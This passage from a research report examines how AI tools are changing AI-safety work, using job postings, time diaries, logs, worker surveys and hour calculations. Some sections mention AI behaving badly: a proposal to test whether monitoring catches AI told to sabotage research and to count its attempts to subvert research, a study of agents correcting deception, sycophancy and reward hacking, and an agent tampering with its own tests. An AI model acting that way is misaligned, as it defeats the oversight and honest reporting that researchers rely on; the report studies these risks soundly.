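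*S*<sub>t</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j,0</sub>(*s*<sub>j,t</sub> − *s*<sub>j,0</sub>) + Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>j,t</sub> − *w*<sub>j,0</sub>)*s*<sub>j,t</sub>

*S* is the share of all postings that mention the task, *w*<sub>j</sub> is the share of postings that belong to job type *j*, and *s*<sub>j</sub> is the share of postings of that type that mention the task. The first sum is the change within job types, and the second is the change in the mix of job types. The following figures, which are invented, are for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

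| Job type | Share of postings, 2023 | Share of postings, 2026 | Mention the task, 2023 | Mention the task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 60% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Governance | 40% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The share of all postings that mention the task rises 19 percentage points, from 6% to 25%. Changes within job types account for 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points, or about three-quarters of the increase, and the change in the mix of job types accounts for 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 5 points. If the first sum uses the 2026 mix and the second uses the 2023 task shares, the split becomes 17 points and 2 points. Both versions are valid, so a study should report both or their average.

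Atalay and colleagues applied the formula to 7.8 million advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They grouped words into five kinds of task, such as analytic work ("design", "evaluate") and routine mental work ("bookkeeping", "calculate"), and counted how often each kind appeared per 1,000 words. They used census data to weight occupations by number of workers. About 88% of the change in tasks between 1950 and 2000 took place within job titles.

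Machinists, for example, kept the same job title as computer-controlled machine tools spread between the 1980s and 1990s, but their job advertisements changed. Words for routine manual work fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000, and words for analytic work rose from 3.8 to 6.6.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite in China between 2022 and 2026. The share of tasks that language models could do fell mainly because employers posted fewer of the jobs that contained them. Within the remaining occupations, the mix of tasks hardly changed. The two studies differ in country, period and definition of a task, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Perhaps employers can change which jobs they advertise within months, while the content of a job takes years to change. Either way, researchers studying safety work over three years can't assume that most of the change happens within jobs.

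The formula works only if the job types are broad and stable. A type that did not exist in the first year has a starting weight of zero, so all of its tasks count as a change in the mix, even if employers have only renamed an old job. New titles are common over long periods. Atalay and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the titles that were the most common in their occupation in the 1950s had disappeared by the 1990s.

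A change within jobs is not necessarily task creation either, because researchers may have taken over an old task from workers in another kind of job.

### What the 80,000 Hours job board shows

The 80,000 Hours job board lists positions that the nonprofit considers useful for reducing serious risks, including those from AI. Between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026, the board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organizations. Each posting has one or more tags for its main skills, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Research is the most common tag, at 43% of postings, followed by policy at 24.4% and software engineering at 20.7%. Information security appears in 18.7%.

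The mix varies a lot between employers. Information security appears in 48.7% of the 645 postings from AI labs (here Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) and in about 12% of all other postings. The overall share of security jobs therefore depends heavily on the proportion of postings that come from labs. If labs went from 10% to 25% of postings and nothing else changed, the overall share for information security would rise from about 16% to 21%.

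One employer can also dominate a category. The UK's AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. A third of its postings call for software engineering, compared with 11.7% of those from the other public institutions.

This analysis uses skill tags rather than tasks, so it does not measure reinstatement. A researcher who moved from writing test questions by hand to supervising AI agents would have the tag "research" before and after. The published shares also combine all three years, so they don't show changes in skills either. Comparing years would take some care because the board split its "operations" tag in mid-2024.

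The postings could still serve as a starting sample for a study of tasks if researchers can recover their full text. The AI Security Institute's 215 postings come to about 70 a year, and dividing those into a few job types might leave only 20 in each. If 6 of 20 postings mention a task, the share is 30%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. With samples this small, it would make sense to pool organizations or years, or to look only for large changes.

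The 80,000 Hours job board added an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, according to *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. As with headcounts, postings can increase without any new tasks. Some of the growth may not even reflect more hiring, because 80,000 Hours says it has become better at finding jobs to list.

The board's selection of jobs may also have changed. Postings that call for policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or the board's editors may have looked harder for policy jobs.

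### Work that advertisements miss

Advertisements describe the people an organization hopes to hire, not the work its current staff do. Suppose a team of 40 hires ten people in a year and nobody leaves. If all ten advertisements mention monitoring a model's written reasoning, a task new to the team, the task appears in 100% of postings, but only 10 of the 50 staff were hired to do it. Advertisements can also miss a new task entirely if existing staff take it on and the team never advertises it.

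Atalay and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the tasks in all existing jobs from the accumulated advertisements of earlier years. More than four-fifths of the change still took place within job titles. But this method seems to assume that people keep doing the tasks they were hired for, which is doubtful in a field that changes as quickly as AI safety.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita instead assume that AI development jobs make up the same share of employment in each occupation as they do of postings. On that basis, they estimate that 519,000 people in the United States work in AI development. They note that nobody has tested the assumption directly for AI jobs.

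An advertisement can also be a poor guide to the job. CSET warns that some postings are "ghost jobs" that employers do not intend to fill, and that others copy standard templates or list qualities the employer would like but does not expect to get.

Many senior jobs are never advertised publicly, which is a more serious problem for measuring new tasks. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they want people with long experience, but they may not advertise those posts. MATS Research found that safety organizations rely heavily on having worked with a candidate before or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Labs also move engineers from other teams into many of the jobs that put safety methods into their products. If AI mostly creates work for experienced people, such as supervising AI agents, advertisements will tend to understate reinstatement.

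Advertisements are even less reliable for measuring displacement. A task may disappear from the text because AI has taken it over, but also because a contractor now does it or the employer thinks it too obvious to mention. Sometimes the employer stops advertising the whole job. A task can also stay in the text after AI has taken over most of it. For example, an employer may still advertise for someone to "write evaluations" when the person will mainly correct AI-written drafts. A falling share therefore needs checking with the team or against records of its AI use.

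### Comparing advertisements with what hiring managers expect

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected a shift toward experienced staff. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving toward having AI agents build entire software features on their own. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They also expected to value judgment about what to study and the ability to direct AI systems more than they do now.

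Yet at the time of the interviews, technical teams still strongly preferred researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. The interviews are therefore more a forecast than a record of change that had already happened. They are also of limited use as measurements. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work.

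On the job board, most AI-related postings in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience, and these jobs also grew the most. These results differ from those of the interviews but do not contradict them, partly because the interviews cover a later period and partly because the board misses many senior posts. The shortage of supervisors also complicates the comparison, because an organization with nobody to train newcomers will prefer experienced applicants even if AI has not taken over any junior work.

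Separating duties from requirements would help distinguish these explanations. If advertisements for the same type of job require more experience but list the same duties, employers have become more selective, but the work has not clearly changed. If "direct AI agents that run experiments" replaces "run experiments", the work has probably changed, and researchers can ask those teams who ran the experiments before and who runs them now.

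## Recording how safety researchers spend their time

Job advertisements and task lists can show that a safety team's work now includes directing AI agents, but not how many hours that takes or what the staff do less of. Records of working time show both in hours, so time added to some tasks can be compared with time lost from others. Nobody appears to have published such records for a safety team from before and after it adopted AI tools. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of technical workers, trials with software developers, and logs of AI use by seven staff at METR.

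### What hours add to a count of tasks

Some tasks take far more of a worker's time than others. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working time for nearly 18,000 tasks in the O*NET database. By an earlier measure, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take about 16% of the therapist's time. Weighting tasks by time also changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed to AI.

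The researchers calculated the time spent on a task by multiplying how often someone does it by how long it takes each time. For example, five half-hour meetings a week take two and a half hours. O*NET records how often people do each task but not how long it takes, so they had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer. They then looked for durations that fit those comparisons and added up to a normal working day. A safety team can get better figures by asking its own staff. The American Time Use Survey is no substitute because its categories are too broad to show individual work tasks.

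Growth in output is a poor measure of how researchers spend their hours. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this might mean for researchers' total output, in an analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI sped up only coding, the simplest model multiplies their total output by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

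How easily code can substitute for other research work hardly affects that result, but it does affect how much time researchers spend coding. In the model, they now spend 17% of their time coding if code is a poor substitute and 83% if it is a good one. The same eightfold increase in code could therefore accompany a large fall or a large rise in coding hours. Kwa suggests measuring how time is divided at Anthropic to narrow this down.

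### Recall surveys, diaries and automatic logs

In a recall survey, people estimate how they spent a past week or month. In a diary, they write down their activities, either throughout the day or at the end of it. An automatic log records computer activity, which people or software then sort into tasks.

| Method | Works well for | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall survey | Covering many organizations cheaply; asking why something changed | Exact hours; effects of AI that people misjudge |
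| Diary | Meetings and other work away from the screen; the purpose of the work | Overlapping tasks; days when people forget to fill it in |
| Automatic log | Short activities and frequent switching | Thinking, conversations, and the purpose of what is on screen |

Surveys about AI often ask people how much time it saves them, which is hard to judge. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a trial run by METR. They had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

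The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The gap between perception and measurement is still relevant, especially because the measured times also came from the developers, who reported them task by task. They could apparently report how long a task had taken but not how much AI had changed that time. This is a good reason to ask safety staff for their hours soon after they do the work, and to calculate the effect of AI from those hours.

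Becker and colleagues also had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time coding and more reviewing AI output, writing prompts and waiting. Many of them would probably have recorded all of this as "coding" in a diary.

AI agents have since made it harder to say how long a task takes. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Some also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated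 while an agent ran. A diary therefore needs a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to count only the time a person spends attending to each task, however long the agent runs.

Researchers can apply a similar rule to automatic logs. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted once, even if several agents were running.

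A language model then estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI. Its estimates implied that AI had made these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR treats those figures as soft upper limits on the gain in productivity. When several staff made their own estimates at the end of the day, all were lower than the model's. So even with a log, it's still hard to judge how long the work would have taken without AI.

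METR told the model to give zero minutes to setting up and managing agents, because nobody would need to do this without AI. That makes sense when measuring productivity, but a study of task creation would have to keep those hours because they may be new work. The ten-minute windows also miss time spent reading an agent's output without typing, and they count one short message as a full ten minutes. Transcripts contain no meetings or policy memos, so a log like this would cover very little governance work.

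All three methods need a category for breaks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) used a survey to separate active work from leisure during working hours, and found that AI raised leisure's share of those hours by 1.3 percentage points among users. If a form lists only work tasks, people will either assign their breaks to a task or leave them out.

### The GovAI proposal

The most detailed plan for collecting this kind of data comes from a group led by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (March 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development, which they define to include safety and security research. They also want to track whether people can still understand and control the research. Automation could free up time for this oversight, but it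 could also produce far more code and experiments that need checking.

Five of the metrics come from experiments, such as testing how well AI does research tasks and whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system told to sabotage those tasks. Two come from staff surveys, on productivity and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Three would come from monitoring everyday work to record how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The other four come from company records: the number of researchers, what the company uses its computing power for, computing's share of research spending, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

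In Metric 6, the staff survey, researchers would report how much faster AI makes them and how many hours a week it saves for each type of task. They would also describe how their daily tasks have shifted. Chan and colleagues think that companies could easily run the survey and that comparing safety teams with other teams would show where AI helps more.

They also acknowledge that researchers may not report gains from an automated task once they stop thinking of it as part of their job, and that the survey does not capture new kinds of tasks that automation creates, such as spending much more time reviewing AI logs. The survey could therefore miss both complete displacement and reinstatement. The open question about shifting tasks might reveal some new work, but nobody could add up the answers without hours or a fixed task list.

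Metric 8, the time log, would fill part of this gap. Chan and colleagues call it an "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking app. Software would use AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories. Eight of these cover ordinary research activities, such as designing experiments and attending meetings. Three cover work with AI tools: directing coding assistants, reviewing AI-generated output, and debugging an AI system's behavior or output. Companies would report the mean and median share of time in each category. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift in time from the first group to the second as strong evidence of automation.

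These categories would cause trouble in safety research, because AI is often the subject of the work as well as a tool. A researcher who prompts a model to see whether it will deceive a user is running an experiment, but on screen this looks much like prompting a coding assistant. Software that sorts by appearance alone might record that a team had automated much of its research when it had only started a new study. Each entry needs a second label for whether the AI system is the tool or the subject, and staff would probably have to add or correct it themselves.

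A log of safety work should report hours as well as shares, because a task's share can fall while its hours rise. When it divides total time among categories, it should use means, since medians for different categories do not generally add up to 100%. The category "reviewing AI-generated output" is too broad, because it combines checking code, which is an old task, with examining the record of an agent's actions, which may be a new one.

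Chan and colleagues list other limits that better categories would not remove. A log can't measure mental effort or thinking away from the computer, and how people spend their time can change because the company's priorities have changed. Staff may also object to the software on privacy grounds. Privacy is a bigger problem in a safety team of five, where an average can reveal what one person does all day. Keeping the recordings on each person's own computer and sharing only weekly totals for larger groups might help.

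### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people who do technical work. The largest group was academics and PhD students (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders or managers (48). It was not a survey of the safety field, though some of METR's staff took part.

METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with a much larger share of METR staff and their networks. It paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200 each. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey, so the results may not represent technical workers in general.

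Most surveys ask about speed. METR also asked about value, meaning how much more useful work people produced because of AI. It worded this question in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset.

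In an earlier note, METR (2026) illustrated the difference with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pieces of code a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pieces of code. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two.

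Companion notes from METR give the general formulas:

- Uplift on old tasks = Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j,0</sub>*x*<sub>j,0</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j,1</sub>*x*<sub>j,0</sub>
- Uplift on new tasks = Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j,0</sub>*x*<sub>j,1</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *t*<sub>j,1</sub>*x*<sub>j,1</sub>

*t*<sub>j</sub> is the time that one unit of task *j* takes and *x*<sub>j</sub> is the number of units. The index 0 means before AI and 1 means after. "New tasks" in these formulas means everything in the later workload, including old kinds of work. The formula for the later workload requires a pre-AI time for every task, but a task like auditing an AI agent's transcripts has none, because there were no agents to audit. Measures of speed therefore can't capture reinstatement, and a study has to count the hours spent on such tasks separately.

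METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also do different kinds of work. If knowledge of the trial did affect their answers, a safety team's reported gains could change from year to year because of what its members have read. METR also looked more closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases and concluded that both people had overstated the gain.

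The survey asked participants how they divide their working time among activities and how much they use AI in each. These answers may be the most useful part of the survey for measuring task change, but METR has not analyzed them because it collected more data than it had the capacity to study. Some answers will need cleaning, since impossible time allocations were by far the most common data problem and METR flagged people only if even the low ends of their answers added up to 150% or more. An online form could prevent such errors by rejecting hours that don't match the person's total.

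One round of answers would show only how people spent their time in early 2026. METR wants to survey the same participants again. If the time questions stay the same, the new answers could show how their hours have changed.

### Anthropic's 27 percent

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents said that, on average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. These figures are already old. Kwa mentions a March 2026 Anthropic survey in which the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. The 2025 answers were also not anonymous, so employees may have been reluctant to criticize their company's product.

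The result that sounds most like task creation is that 27% of the work staff did with Claude "wouldn't have been done otherwise". Most of this work is probably a volume effect. Staff gave examples such as writing documentation and tests, building dashboards, scaling up projects, and exploring ideas that wouldn't have been worth testing by hand. Software teams did all of these things before AI, but less often. As described, none of the examples has the new object or new action that the task list requires.

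In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff estimated how much of their work with Claude nobody would have done without it. That estimate includes extra work on existing tasks as well as new tasks. A researcher who ran 50 experiments with Claude, but would have run only 10 without it, could truthfully answer 80% even if none of them was a new kind of task.

The 27% figure also describes work done with Claude rather than human hours. If Claude builds a dashboard and a person spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the new task adds 20 minutes of human work, however long the dashboard would have taken by hand. The figure excludes new tasks that people do without Claude.

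In a small sample from METR's transcript analysis, this kind of extra work accounted for 3.5 of one staff member's 8 code contributions. The staff member would not have done those 3.5 without AI, and they made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

The answer options make the 27% less precise than it looks. Staff chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), with no separate option for zero. Averages of such answers usually use the midpoint of each band, so someone whose true answer is zero counts as 10%. If 50 people in 100 chose 0–20%, 25 chose 20–40%, 15 chose 40–60% and 10 chose 60–80%, the average would be 27%, but it should be 22% if everyone in the lowest band meant zero. If Anthropic used midpoints, the staff's true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

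Wide bands also hide changes over time. A person whose share rises from 2% to 18% stays in the same band, while a rise from 19% to 21% adds 20 points to the score. A question about new tasks needs exact numbers as answers, or at least a separate option for zero and narrow bands near the bottom, where most answers are likely to be.

For 11 types of task, Anthropic asked staff separately how Claude had changed the time they spent and the amount they produced. Time fell slightly for almost all of the tasks and output rose by more, as one would expect if a volume effect had offset much of the displacement. But staff answered on a scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so the results can't be converted into hours. Some people spent more time, often because they had to clean up Claude's code. Anthropic could not tell where the saved time went, and reviewing Claude's output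 was not one of the 11 tasks.

Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The share that involved building new features rose from 14% to 37%. Because of how the transcripts were sampled, the rise shows only a change in the mix of tasks, and the company warns that staff did not necessarily do more feature work in total.

### Asking about new tasks directly

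*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on a survey that included the question missing from Anthropic's. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including software developers, journalists and teachers. In each of two rounds, they invited 115,000 people and received about 25,000 complete responses (roughly 22%). The results below come from the late 2024 round.

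They asked whether chatbots had increased people's workload and offered three answers: yes, with more of the same job tasks; yes, with new types of job tasks; or no. Respondents who reported new types of tasks then described them in their own words. This single question distinguishes an increase in existing tasks from the creation of new ones.

Among chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools, about 5% reported more of the same tasks and 8% reported new ones. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them or offered training, about 17% of users reported new tasks. About 4% of people who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work because of chatbots. Among teachers who had not used one, 10% did, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A survey of safety work should therefore include people who don't use AI tools, since they may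 have to deal with what others produce with them.

The written answers are essential because people define "new" broadly. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, such as prompting a chatbot to write marketing copy. On a safety task list, that would be an old task done with a new tool. Another 35% involved checking quality or dealing with ethics and compliance, which seem more likely to include truly new tasks. Most of the rest involved introducing AI tools, and this work may shrink once the tools are in place.

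Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers to official employment records and found no average effect of chatbot use on earnings or recorded hours, ruling out effects larger than 2%. This held even for people with new AI-related tasks. If these people gained tasks while their hours stayed the same, they must have spent less time on something else, unless they worked extra hours that employers did not record. Time records are the obvious way to find out which activities they spent less time on.

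In their survey, Humlum and Vestergaard did not ask how many hours the new tasks took or which tasks people had stopped doing. When asked how they expected to use the time saved, 85% of users chose other tasks, but this does not show how they actually used it.

### A worked example in hours

In this invented example, a safety team grows from ten people to twelve, each working 40 hours a week, while it adopts AI tools.

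| Activity | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 160 | 80 | −80 |
| Experiments | 140 | 160 | +20 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Reviewing AI output | 0 | 90 | +90 |
| Auditing agent transcripts | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| **Total** | **400** | **480** | **+80** |

The team now produces three times as much code, and AI does five-sixths of the coding. At the old rate, that much code would take people 480 hours to write. People now write the remaining sixth, which takes the 80 hours shown in the table.

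Coding has lost 80 hours overall. As with the test questions in the first section, the split between displacement and the volume effect depends on the order of calculation:

| Order of calculation | Displacement | Volume effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over at the old volume, then volume triples | −133 | +53 | −80 |
| Volume triples, then AI takes over at the new volume | −400 | +320 | −80 |

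Calculated at the old volume of work, AI takes over five-sixths of 160 hours, or 133 hours. The remaining 27 hours then triple to 80, which adds back 53 hours of human work. Calculated at the new volume, people would first have needed 320 more hours, and AI then takes over five-sixths of the full 480, or 400 hours. Both calculations are correct, but displacement is three times as large in the second.

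The difference is 267 hours of coding that nobody on the team did. Whether those hours count as lost human work depends on what the team would have done without AI. If it would never have written the extra code, nobody lost those hours and 133 is the better figure, but if it would have hired people to write all of it, 400 is better.

The truth may lie in between. Suppose the team would have increased its coding by half without AI, from 160 to 240 hours. AI does five-sixths of that work, so the displacement is 200 hours. The volume effect is then 120 hours, made up of the 80 hours of growth that would have happened anyway and 40 hours that people spend on code the team would not have written without AI. The total change is still −80 hours.

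The number of hours added by new tasks also depends on which tasks count as new. If reviewing AI output and auditing transcripts both count, new tasks add 150 hours. If reviewing AI output is part of coding, new tasks add only 60 hours, and coding takes 170 hours instead of 80. Someone could then report that coding hours had risen slightly, from 160 to 170, although AI now does most of the coding.

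Under the rule for the task list, reviewing AI-written code is an old task, so 60 is the better estimate if all 90 hours were spent reviewing code. Some of the time may have gone to other work, such as checking whether an agent had tampered with its own tests. The first record also has no line for review, although the team presumably reviewed its members' code before AI wrote any. Those hours must be included in the 160 for coding, so part of the increase from 0 to 90 comes from a change in the form.

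The changes in the other two rows can't be split between automation and growth without records of output. Time spent on experiments rose by 20 hours, but AI may have automated 40 hours of that work while growth added 60. Shares also need totals beside them, because experiments fell from 35% to 33% of the team's time even though people spent more hours on them.

### Questions that would settle both points

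The questions below are a proposal that nobody has tested on a safety team. They use Humlum and Vestergaard's distinction between more work and new work, and they also cover hours, which Humlum and Vestergaard's survey does not.

1. "How many hours did you work in the past seven days, and how many of them did you spend on each task below?" The form uses the fixed task list, with extra lines for breaks and for anything not listed. It accepts the answer only if the hours add up.
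2. "How many hours did you spend checking each of the following: a colleague's code, AI-written code, AI-written text or analysis, the record of an AI agent's actions?" Staff need to answer this before the team adopts AI tools as well as afterwards. In the example, the answers would show how much of the 90 hours belongs with coding.
3. "How much of each product did the team finish this month?" The team's lead can take this from existing records. Products should be of similar size and difficulty, such as completed evaluations, because AI may write more lines of code to do the same job.
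4. "If no AI tools had been available, how much of this would the team have produced anyway, including by hiring people?" People should give a number, with zero allowed, and a range if they are unsure. This determines where the displacement falls between 133 and 400 hours.
5. "Did you do anything this week that nobody on the team did in 2023? What did you work on, what did you do to it, and how many hours did it take?" The coders who maintain the task list then decide whether the task is new. Respondents only describe it.
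6. "Is there a task that people on the team did in 2023 and nobody does now? What happened to it?" The options should include that AI does it, that another team or a contractor does it, and that nobody needs it anymore.

Question 4 is the weakest because it is about a situation that never happened, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can judge such situations. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about AI's effect on the value of employees' work. A team lead who sets the budget may also know better what the team would have hired for. Even so, it would be wise to publish the results calculated from both the lowest and highest plausible answers.

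Staff can best answer the first two questions in a short diary at the end of each day, with an automatic log to check the entries on screen-based work. They can answer the others once a quarter. The diary weeks should be random, because a safety team's work in the week before a model release may be very different from its work a month later. If the diary takes ten minutes a day, twelve people will spend ten hours a week on it, or about 2% of the team's time, so most teams would probably accept at most a few weeks a year.

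## Measuring which safety tasks AI has taken over

To conclude that AI has displaced people from a safety task, a study needs evidence that AI can do the task, that AI does it at work, and that people spend fewer hours on it as a result. Time records can show that a safety team spends fewer hours on a task, but not that AI is the reason. Evidence about AI often shows only that a model does well on a test, and safety staff may still do the same task by hand.

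AI safety now has strong evidence about what AI can do in tests. Evidence about daily work comes mainly from Anthropic's company-wide figures, and there is still no evidence about lost hours.

### From a test score to fewer hours

Potential automation is what AI can do in a test, and realized automation is what it does in daily work. Each step toward displacement needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
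|---|---|---|
| Potential automation | AI completes the task in a test that resembles the real work | Assuming that a good score on an easier task carries over |
| Realized automation | Records of finished work that show what AI did and what people did | Counting everyone who uses AI, however little it does for them |
| Displacement | Human hours on the task before and after, including time spent checking AI's work | Treating AI's share of the output as a share of lost hours |

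Suppose a team spends 100 hours a month grading a model's answers to safety tests, and AI could do 80 hours of that work. The team uses AI for only half of its tests, so AI replaces 40 hours of staff grading. Staff then spend 10 hours checking AI's grades, so human work falls by only 30 hours. Someone could describe the task as 80%, 40% or 30% automated, depending on whether they meant the work AI could do, the work it does, or the staff time it saves.

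Economists often measure potential automation with scores published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic has compared these scores with records of how people use Claude. It suggests that actual use may fall short of the potential because models have limitations and legal constraints slow adoption. In safety work, a confidentiality agreement might stop an outside evaluator from giving a developer's unpublished documents to another company's model, even if the model could review them well.

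### What automated researchers can do

The best evidence that AI could automate some safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults in AI models. These "alignment failures" included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

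For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code.

The score for each benchmark (a standard test) was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

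closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that work on all of them. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 30%, while the ordinary average would be 50%.

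The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could detect only large losses. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, half of them by roughly 10 to 12 points, so a company might not want to use them as they are.

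For comparison, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

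The agents had an advantage in this comparison because people submitted a method once and could not revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and learned from the scores. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore see the result as support for a division of labor in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them.

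An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the computing used for training, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. If the agents' methods work in practice, employers would have a strong reason to stop paying people for this task.

To test whether agents still need people to choose what to try, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one. In the first set, agents had to implement the idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Both sets reached similar scores, so the human ideas brought no measurable gain. But all the agents read the same survey of published research, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

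### Why a score matters

The agents could improve only because every attempt produced a score. Methods were also judged by their benchmark results, so a persuasive but wrong argument had little chance of misleading a human judge. Much safety research has no such test, including work on finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, and on supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. AI might produce convincing work on these problems that contains errors nobody notices. The study does not show whether AI can do this kind of research.

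New failures are difficult for a similar reason. If nobody has built a benchmark for a problem, the agents have nothing to measure improvement against. Some failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so the agents could make far fewer attempts than they can with 30-minute training runs.

In this study, people still inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. A task list should therefore have separate entries for "find a training method for a failure that has a benchmark" and "build and validate a benchmark." The study is evidence of potential automation only for finding the method.

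Anthropic has some early evidence on research judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing a next step is a much smaller task than deciding which safety problems to study.

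A good result in a test may also fail to carry over to daily work. In an earlier study, Anthropic had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher in seven days, and the agents raised this to 97% in five more days for about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

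In a more realistic experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that AI could do much of the work of alignment training, but Anthropic still used its usual process to produce the released model.

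### What Claude does at Anthropic

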